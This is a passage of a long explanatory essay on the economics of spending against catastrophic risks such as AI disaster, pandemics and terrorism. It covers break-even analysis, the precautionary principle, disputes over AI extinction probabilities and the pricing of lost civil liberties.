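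The full model requires a more explicit assumption about what the spending achieves. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The baseline also places the danger ten years ahead and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Most of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 in the baseline solution instead of 0.01, and neither number is based on evidence about what safety work has achieved.

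| Jones's assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Value of a life $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% |

The right amount to spend on lowering the chance of catastrophe is sometimes zero. Under Jones's rule of thumb, spending is worthwhile when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the length of the period in years (10 in the baseline), the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), and the value of removing all of that risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. If mitigation is five times less effective, the product falls to 0.6 and the country should spend nothing, as it should if the risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million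 simulations with varying assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

The larger percentages fail a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs 1.58 years' output, or about $134,000 a person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares a life worth 180 years of consumption with the satisfaction from a single year of consumption, although the person makes the sacrifice in each of ten years. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) warns against a similar mistake, comparing annual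 costs of protection with total expected losses rather than annual ones.

If the sacrifice counts every year, the 10 drops out of the rule of thumb, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. The rough estimate of 1.8% also falls tenfold, to about 0.2% of GDP a year over a decade. That would still be more than $50 billion a year in the United States, so Jones may well be right that the country spends far too little. But that case depends on finding safety work whose first dollars achieve much more than the baseline assumes.

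### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones also draws a comparison with the pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, similar spending may seem reasonable.

The comparison shows that a rich society can bear such a loss, but not that the loss was worthwhile. Nobody chose 4% by weighing costs against deaths averted, and much of it came from millions of people deciding for themselves to stay at home. The value of accepting the loss depends on how many more people would have died without it, whereas the 0.3% measures only the size of the danger. Jones concedes in the paper's introduction that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal, although he writes in the conclusion that the spending "made sense".

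In 2020, Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have given up at most 28% of GDP to avoid all of the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. But no government could have prevented every death.

### The case from present lives

Shulman and Thornley make a more concrete case than Jones because they start with a list of things to fund, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and put its probability at about 1.85% over the decade, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They assume the package would lower this probability by 0.1 percentage points.

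Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, such a cut would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, still exceeds the cost.

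Most of these choices are cautious, but the 0.1 points is a guess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. They also assume that a dollar buys roughly ten times as much safety as in Jones's baseline, so their programme easily passes the check above, while Jones's fails.

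The case for the package's pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an imaginary planner who acts for humanity as a whole. Jones takes it as given that companies will develop advanced AI (he examines how much risk faster growth is worth in a separate paper), but this planner can decide against developing it. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction and, if some of that risk cannot be removed, may prefer to do without AI that can replace all human labour.

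This result depends on how much good extreme wealth can do. If welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption rises, no amount of growth can make up for risking extinction. Without a ceiling, a big enough economic boom can outweigh that risk, though even then the planner would pay substantial sums for safety. Because the planner cares about humanity's long-run welfare, Growiec and Prettner's argument includes future generations, whereas Shulman and Thornley's can be limited to people alive today.

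Posner's *Catastrophe* contains an earlier and rougher version of the case. He divides a government's yearly spending against a danger by the loss the danger would cause. He imagines a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. Valuing each life at $7 million and adding $300 trillion for other harms, he puts the loss at $1 quadrillion. The government was spending about $2 billion a year, which would be the right amount if the yearly chance of such an attack were 2 in a million. Anyone who thinks the attack is more likely than that should want to spend more. Parson guesses that the chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

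Parson objects that the method ignores what the money can achieve. The right amount to spend is nothing if no available measure would lower the probability, and it may be much less than the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the danger entirely. He is also unpersuaded by Posner's decision to value lives a hundred times lower when the risk is below one in a million. Posner values the loss from human extinction by an asteroid at $600 trillion: 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future people, at $50,000 each. A smaller asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people is more likely, so those lives get the ordinary value of $2 million each, and the loss comes to $3 quadrillion, five times the figure for extinction. Using the ordinary value in both cases would strengthen Posner's argument for more asteroid defence.

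### Why the sums do not add up

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government would get the wrong total if it worked out separately what it is worth to prevent each catastrophe, such as an AI disaster, a pandemic or a nuclear war, and then added up the results.

In one example, two catastrophes will both happen at a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Consumption is 1 today, and welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, a standard way to express that a dollar matters more to the poor. If society averts neither catastrophe, total welfare (today's plus the future date's) is −1 − 4 = −5. Averting one at no cost raises it to −1 − 2 = −3, and averting both at no cost raises it to −1 − 1 = −2.

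Society would give up 40% of its consumption at both dates to avert one catastrophe, because −3 divided by 0.6 is −5, the same welfare it had before. It would likewise give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more after the first large one. Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption.

| Catastrophes averted | Welfare if averting is free | Welfare if each costs 35% |
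|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | −5 |
| One | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | −2 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since its 40% benefit exceeds its 35% cost, but society does best to avert only one catastrophe. If there were only one catastrophe, society would give up 33% to avert it. The second danger raises this to 40% because it would leave people poorer, which would make consumption matter more to them.

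Martin and Pindyck also apply the method to seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. Taken one at a time, the dangers would justify sacrifices that add up to about 46% of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34%. The choice of which to avert depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it loses value more slowly, society should act against pandemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not climate change or earthquakes. If it loses value faster, climate change joins the list, and bioterrorism and storms drop off. The result for bioterrorism also depends on Martin and Pindyck's assumption that an attack would kill few people and lower consumption by 3%. If they had used Posner's 100 million deaths, bioterrorism probably would not drop off the list.

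The problem arises only when the sums are large compared with the whole economy. The European duty to screen DNA orders, at an average of €660 million a year, is far too small to change how much an extra euro is worth to Europeans, so RAND could reasonably assess it alone. But a government that spent several per cent of GDP on AI safety would have to reconsider how much it could afford to spend on pandemics.

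### People who do not yet exist

Most of these sums would grow if they included future generations. Jones tries a modest version, which adds one further population the size of today's and counts each newborn life as worth twice the remaining life of a middle-aged adult. This triples what is at stake and raises the optimal share from 15.8% to 29.5%. (With the sacrifice counted in every year, it would turn the baseline's zero into a small positive share.)

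Whether to count future people at all is a moral question. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, reviews the main positions in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). On the total view, more people with good lives is a gain, so extinction destroys the value of every life that might have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Leigh leans towards giving future lives some weight. He also questions whether the discount rates economists apply to income make sense for lives. At a rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

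If future lives count in full, they outweigh everything else. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, this is worth $10 trillion, about a third of yearly US output. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not reason this way, because the resulting policies would impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. They would have governments count future people only as far as present citizens are willing to pay to benefit them. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, enough in their view to build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin again.

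In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count, but disputes the calculation. The trillion people will live only if humanity also survives every later danger. In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*. If *r* is 20%, which is close to Ord's estimate for this century, the future is worth four centuries of human life.

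In this model, a policy that removes a share *f* of this century's risk and does not change later risks is worth *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%. When the starting risk is higher, the policy reduces the chance of extinction this century by more, but humanity's expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than a trillion lives.

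More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one. If a policy instead cuts the risk by a tenth in every century to come, it is worth only five-ninths of a century.

Reducing the risk becomes hugely valuable again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century would then give humanity an expected 1,000 more centuries, and removing a tenth of the present risk would add 20 expected centuries instead of a tenth of a century. Many people who worry about extinction believe humanity is passing through a dangerous period of this kind and will be much safer once it has learned to control its new technologies. Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak. If he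 is right, Jones's single extra generation may be a better estimate than the trillion. Shulman and Thornley's case for the $400 billion package holds either way, because it relies only on the benefits to people alive now.

### Paying with money and paying with liberty

All these figures measure how much money people would exchange for safety, not how much freedom a government may take. The value of a statistical life comes from choices in which people gave up money, such as taking a safer job at lower pay. A worker's wage doesn't show what she would want in return for letting the police read her messages. Imprisoning one person in a hundred also can't be treated as a 1% loss shared by everyone, as a 1% income tax can.

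Posner runs into this difficulty in his own book. After measuring the threat of bioterrorism, he mainly proposes stronger police powers, control over who may do certain research and what they may publish, and wider limits on civil liberties. Parson observes that such burdens are especially hard to express in money, and that Posner drops his cost-benefit method at this point without comment. Posner argues instead that security has to be balanced against liberty and that civil libertarians underrate the danger. Parson has some sympathy with that conclusion, and adds that a catastrophic attack would lead to far harsher restrictions. But he thinks those who argue for security have not shown that they respect civil liberties either, and he is "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust with the decision.

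## What can be decided when the probability is unknown?

Forecasts of the probability of an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster can differ by a factor of a hundred, and a calculation that starts from such a forecast is no more reliable than the forecast. Break-even analysis can often avoid this problem because it starts from the cost of the measure instead.

### The break-even probability

On the basic comparison, a measure breaks even when *p* × *r* × *L* equals its total cost, *C*, which happens at

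*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

For the hypothetical duty to screen DNA orders, the break-even probability is €650 million / (0.2 × €5 trillion), or about 1 in 1,500 a year. Ministers voting on the duty don't have to agree on how likely the pandemic is, only on whether it is likelier than that. A minister who puts the chance at 1 in 100 and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000 can both vote yes, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 will vote no.

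They still need figures for *r* and *L*. If screening removes only 10% of the risk, the break-even probability doubles to about 1 in 770, and the second minister no longer supports screening.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart used this method to judge American spending on security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2009, according to Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than before the attacks. Mueller and Stewart assume that older measures, together with a more watchful public, remove 50% of the risk, and that the new money removes a further 45%. They put the damage from a typical attack at $100 million, which they consider high for something like the car bomb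 that failed in New York's Times Square in 2010. The break-even number of attacks is then

$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 a year

or more than four a day. Strictly, this is the number that would succeed if there were no protection at all. The new spending would stop 45% of them, or 750, and 750 attacks at $100 million each come to $75 billion. Even two a day is far beyond anything the United States has faced.

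Most of the assumptions favour the spending. The $75 billion leaves out private security, passengers' lost time and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and few people would believe that all the measures together stop 95% of attacks. The size of the attack matters much more. The table repeats the calculation for larger losses, and its last two rows extend it to disasters that Mueller and Stewart did not consider.

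| Loss per event | Comparable event | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square bomb, had it worked | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | 5 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years |
| $16 trillion | Pandemic as costly to the US as COVID-19 | 1 in 96 years |
| $1 quadrillion | Posner's attack that kills 100 million Americans | 1 in 6,000 years |

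In the lower rows, the spending starts to look like good value. In Cato Unbound's *The Precautionary Principle*, Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland-security official, cites an estimate by Harvard's Graham Allison that the chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade was above 50%. That is about 7% a year, twice the break-even rate for a nuclear bomb.

But the lower rows still assume the 45% reduction, which is hard to believe for a nuclear weapon or a virus, because airport searches and guards at office buildings do little to stop either. Removing 1% of the nuclear risk would justify the $75 billion only if three nuclear attacks would otherwise occur every two years. Mueller and Stewart similarly reply that anybody who fears nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it.

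Judging the budget as a whole also hides differences between individual measures. In a shorter article drawn from their book, Mueller and Stewart find that stronger cockpit doors may be worth their cost but air marshals are not. Protecting an ordinary office building would be worth the cost only if an attack on it were a thousand times more likely than it is.

Conventional terrorism, unlike a catastrophe that has never happened, has a record that can be compared with these thresholds. Attacks have happened for decades, and insurers price the risk. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, from which Mueller and Stewart infer a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. The premium may understate the risk of a very big attack, because the government shares the insurers' largest losses.

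### Losses without a limit

A break-even calculation also needs a figure for *L*, and some dangers may have no sensible one. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved that, under certain conditions, the expected harm from a catastrophe has no upper limit, even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. He called this the dismal theorem.

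Suppose a disaster can cause a loss of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the smallest loss has a 10% chance. If each loss is a hundred times less likely than the one before, they add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to the expected loss, which never exceeds 0.112. If each is only ten times less likely, every loss adds 0.1 and the expected loss grows without limit. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly (more slowly than exponentially, in Weitzman's definition).

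Weitzman argues that extreme outcomes are likelier than scientists' best estimate suggests, because scientists have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited record and may have underestimated it. He also makes the usual assumption that a further loss harms people more the poorer they already are. In the worst cases, that harm rises faster than the probability falls. In theory, there is then no limit to how much society should give up today for one more unit of consumption in that uncertain future. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because any finite record contains little about events more extreme than those in it.

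Weitzman gets usable numbers by putting a ceiling on the loss, a sort of value of a statistical life for civilisation. In one example, the ceiling is 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption and civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the danger.

If welfare is 1,001 minus 1 divided by consumption, and death counts as 0, today's consumption of 1 gives a welfare of 1,000. A 0.5% chance of death lowers expected welfare to 995, and so does giving up five-sixths (83%) of consumption. If today's welfare is 100 instead of 1,000, the sacrifice equivalent to the same risk falls to 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

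Weitzman's policy advice is modest by comparison. He wants economists to justify leaving extreme outcomes out of a climate model, and he favours more caution about emissions but does not specify how much. He admits that he does not know whether his "generalized precautionary principle" would freeze all progress if people took it literally, or how to compare the dangers of warming with those of remedies such as nuclear power or deliberately altering the climate.

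William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He points out that a fat tail is not enough to produce the theorem's result. Both of the distributions above have one, but only the second gives an infinite total. The theorem also needs a measure of welfare that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepts such a measure should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

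He also looked for tails that are fat enough in data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Large falls in output over a decade were common, especially in poor countries, but the very largest were too rare for the total to be infinite unless people are about twice as averse to risk as economists normally assume. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a country whose economy collapsed could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, while in a global catastrophe there may be nobody left to help.

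Weitzman had already answered the earlier paper in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He argued that Nordhaus uses the same kind of welfare measure in his climate models, so if the measure gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's conclusions are also in doubt. Both accept that a model's results can depend on how it treats the worst outcomes.

The most useful of Nordhaus's objections for policy, similar to Parson's complaint about Posner, is that the theorem does not account for what a measure could achieve. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, then however terrible they are, they should not affect how much a government spends on deflecting smaller ones.

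### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form of it, under which states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people would object to this rule, but it does not specify which measures a government should take.

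In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists and campaigners set out a stronger form of the precautionary principle. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and wanted those who propose the activity to prove that it is safe. Druzin and colleagues use both the weaker and stronger forms in their case for regulating AI. They define the principle in one place as a ban on postponing preventive measures and in another as a call for "extreme caution" whenever the probability of serious harm is unclear. A research programme and some basic rules could satisfy the first definition, but probably not the second.

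The European Commission's 2000 guidance combines precaution with proportionality. Precautions should fit the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, without aiming for zero risk. They should also treat similar cases alike, reflect the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and change as the evidence improves. The Commission considered a total ban excessive in some cases but the only possible response in others.

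The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because precautions carry risks too. For example, if synthetic DNA is sold, somebody may use it to build a pandemic virus, but if all sales are banned, a natural virus may spread while laboratories struggle to make a vaccine. The strong form therefore forbids both the sales and the ban. Mueller and Stewart quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who observes that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of electricity and collapse.

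Sunstein proposes a narrower rule, the anti-catastrophe principle. When regulators face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, they should lean towards maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it brings.

Pure maximin compares policies only by their worst cases. If one policy costs nothing and might at worst allow a million deaths, and another costs half the national income and might at worst allow 999,999, maximin selects the second. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have outcomes that nobody could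 accept. The second condition often fails for new technologies, since people may care a great deal about the cures and wealth they would lose.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis. Anyone who applies the principle must first decide how serious a harm must be, and how much evidence there must be for it, to justify a precaution. They must then apply the same standards to the precaution itself. If there is equally good evidence that the precaution threatens an equally serious harm, they cannot use the principle to recommend it. (Birch's consistency test works in a similar way.) Among the remaining precautions, Steel prefers the less costly.

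Suppose precaution is called for whenever a catastrophe could occur through a known mechanism. Someone could build a virus from purchased DNA, so some precaution is due. But the ban on all sales could also contribute to a catastrophe through a known mechanism, because natural pandemics happen and vaccine developers use synthetic DNA. The ban is therefore ruled out. Screening orders is acceptable, since there is no known way it would cause a catastrophe.

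The result depends on how much evidence of a danger the test requires. In his post for Cato Unbound, Rosenzweig defends broad surveillance by asking his opponents to concede only that his fears of catastrophic terrorism "might, just might, be right". If a bare possibility is enough, surveillance fails Steel's test too, because it might lead to permanent tyranny. A higher standard removes fanciful dangers on both sides but also excludes some real ones that scientists do not yet understand. When the danger and the remedy both meet the standard, Steel's rule gives no answer, and somebody still has to judge which is more likely.

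### Are the probabilities of extinction by AI too unreliable to use?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or leave humanity permanently powerless, vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% among 1,321 AI researchers, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, whose answers clustered around 10%. Their agreement adds little evidence because, as Kauk notes, the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

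The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves the third way, personal judgement. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a record of accurate forecasting.

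A forecaster's good record does not help much either, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes exaggerating very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell confidently which is better. They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a guess reasonable people can reject is not a good enough reason. They would reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

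The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone may ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have had, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. For the same reason, Price thinks those who dismiss the risk of extinction need a far stronger case than those who raise it. He accepts that the probabilities are rough, but a government that waits for better estimates is also making a choice.

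Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers thought the true rate was about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was good even though they had no long record of launches. But they had designed and tested the parts, which is the kind of knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing in forecasts about AI.

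Price also mentions criminal courts, which require strong proof because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. This example favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since restricting liberty also harms people if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A low standard of proof makes sense for investigating a danger, where a false alarm wastes some money, but it is harder to defend for a ban.

Break-even analysis can show where the dispute over probabilities affects the decision. Suppose a measure would remove 1% of the risk that AI kills everyone. Counting only the lives of 330 million Americans, at $7 million each, puts the loss at $2.3 quadrillion. The table compares the break-even probability with the tournament's two medians, each spread evenly over the years to 2100.

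| Yearly cost of the measure | Break-even probability per year | Good forecasters (1 in 20,500) | AI experts (1 in 2,600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 23,100 | Worth it | Worth it |
| $5 billion | 1 in 4,620 | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $50 billion | 1 in 462 | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The two groups would disagree only about the middle row. But the 1% is invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even the lower median may be a vast overestimate. If that median is ten times too high, the cheap measure also fails unless it brings other benefits. This is a good reason to choose measures that do, such as better security against the theft of AI models.

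Two readers' comments on the essay raise further difficulties. One is that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is unclear how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. A policy should also do well whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. The other difficulty is that a break-even comparison needs the probability of catastrophe if the measure is not adopted, whereas forecasters presumably allow for the safety work they expect companies and governments to do. A low forecast may therefore mean that the danger is small or that people will deal with it, and only the first is a reason to do nothing.

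### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As *L* grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero, so a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any measure. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. In it, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However small a chance you give his story, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Narayanan and Kapoor see this reasoning in claims that preventing extinction must take priority over every other problem because extinction would prevent countless future lives. Price replies that the objection does not apply to AI because many experts' estimates of the probability are far from tiny.

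Some regulators ignore risks below a threshold, such as one in a million. Weitzman considers such cut-offs arbitrary, and they also depend on how an official divides up the dangers. Ten thousand separate risks of 1 in 10 million would each fall below that threshold, but together they amount to about 1 in 1,000. Capping the loss, as Nordhaus suggests, stops the stranger from raising his offer forever, but a cap as high as the value of civilisation still allows very large sacrifices.

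When the possible loss is vast and a measure's effect is tiny, a government may be unable to tell whether the measure helps at all. Suppose officials think there is a 51% chance that a rule lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion and a 49% chance that it raises it by the same amount. In expectation, the rule lowers the probability by 1 in 50 billion. Multiplied by a trillion future lives, that is 20 lives saved, but if the two percentages should be reversed, it is 20 lives lost.

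Tracking asteroids does not raise this difficulty, since watching an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit the Earth.

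## How can losses of liberty be counted, and should they be?

A break-even calculation needs the full cost of a measure, including any loss of liberty. In the invented DNA-screening example, the country valued the loss of privacy at €100 million a year. No market sets such a price, so an official who wants one has to ask people how much compensation they would accept, or study how they behave when they know they are being watched. Some philosophers think the calculation should not include such a figure.

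### What people lose, and who loses it

Privacy is the most obvious loss, but protective measures take other liberties too. Free expression and association suffer when people avoid a subject or a group for fear of attracting attention. Quarantines and closed borders restrict movement. Scientists lose freedom of research when they need permission to order a sequence or publish a method. (If a drug arrives late as a result, that belongs under lost innovation, and counting it here as well would count it twice.)

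People also lose protection against abuse of power. A database of everybody's movements may do little harm under the government that builds it but a great deal under a later one. Anyone who counts unlikely pandemics has to count unlikely abuses in the same way, by multiplying their probability by their cost. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a government uses the database to crush its opponents, which would cost the country €20 billion. The database then has an expected cost of €200 million a year, even if nobody has misused it yet.

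Some losses of liberty fall on the people the authorities single out, such as a chemist the police visit because software flagged her order. Others fall on everyone. Even people who never protest are worse off if fear keeps protesters at home and nobody holds the government to account.

The philosopher Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, lists twelve harms of surveillance, including discrimination, loss of trust, abuse of power and chilling effects, where people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think they are watched. The philosopher Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, objects that such a list is ad hoc because nothing shows whether it is complete. He prefers to ask what harm comes from the act of watching, from what the watchers do with the information, and from how people change their behaviour. Surveys mostly measure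 how people feel about being watched, and studies of reading habits measure changed behaviour, but neither measures later misuse of the information, which may be the largest harm.

### Putting a price on privacy

In *Security, At What Cost?* (2010), RAND used a choice experiment to put prices on security measures in Britain. Respondents chose between packages that differed in price and other features, and the researchers inferred how much money would make up for each feature. In ordinary polls, people consider one measure at a time, so they can demand both complete security and complete privacy. The experiment covered passport applications, train travel and the opening ceremony of the Olympic Games.

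| Measure | Average response |
|---|---|
| Passport: give photograph and fingerprints | Would pay £7 |
| Passport: give photograph and DNA | Want £19 off |
| Passport data shared with other government departments | Want £16 off |
| Passport data shared with other European countries | Want £23 off |
| Passport data shared with private companies | Want £30 off |
| Olympic ceremony (£40 ticket): ticket check only | Would pay £0.72 |
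| Olympic ceremony: fingerprint or iris scan | Would pay £1.02 |
| Olympic ceremony: photo ID and ticket check | Would pay £1.20 |

Prices like these can go straight into a cost-benefit analysis. If five million people apply for a passport in a year, sharing their data with companies costs them £150 million. The European study of DNA screening left out the scientists' loss of privacy, which a similar experiment could have priced.

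But the £7 that respondents would pay to give fingerprints must include the value of the safety they expected in return, so an analyst who adds a separate estimate of the safety benefit may count it twice. Respondents also seem to have reacted to what they could see and feel. They preferred walking through an X-ray arch to a pat-down, although, as RAND points out, the machine can store and share its images.

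An average can also hide a severe loss. If 99 applicants would each accept £1 to have their data shared, and one who is hiding from a violent husband would need £2,901, the average is £30. A £30 discount would overpay the 99 and leave the other applicant in danger.

### How fear and self-interest change the answers

People judge a loss of liberty differently when somebody else bears it. In spring 2002, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed about 95 students, most of them at Harvard Law School, for *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* (2003). They asked the students whether airlines should search only passengers who fit a profile, which included race and national origin, if the alternative was to search all passengers and make them wait. They told about half the students that the profile would not pick them out, and told the rest that it would.

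| Extra wait if airlines search everybody | Favour profiling that spares them | Favour profiling that picks them out | White students in the picked-out group | Nonwhite students in the picked-out group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45% | 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 52% | 63% | 31% |
| 60 minutes | 74% | 56% | 66% | 38% |

When the searches would fall on others, 29% of the students rejected profiling to save themselves ten minutes but accepted it to save an hour. Viscusi and Zeckhauser estimate that each additional ten minutes saved raised the probability of support by about 4 percentage points, while being nonwhite lowered it by 27. It would therefore take a saving of about 70 minutes to offset the difference. That figure is very rough, because only 22 of the students were nonwhite, but it suggests that the measured value of liberty depends heavily on whom the researchers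 ask.

Students who expected more deaths from terrorism were no more willing to accept profiling, which is odd if they were trading liberty for safety. They also overvalued certainty. The median student would pay $20 extra per ticket to halve the risk of an attack and $50 to remove it, although removing a risk adds only twice as much safety as halving it. People may also not remember how their fears have changed. *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) reports that more than half the respondents said their estimate of the risk had not risen after September 2001. A survey taken after an attack is therefore a poor guide to what people would have accepted before it.

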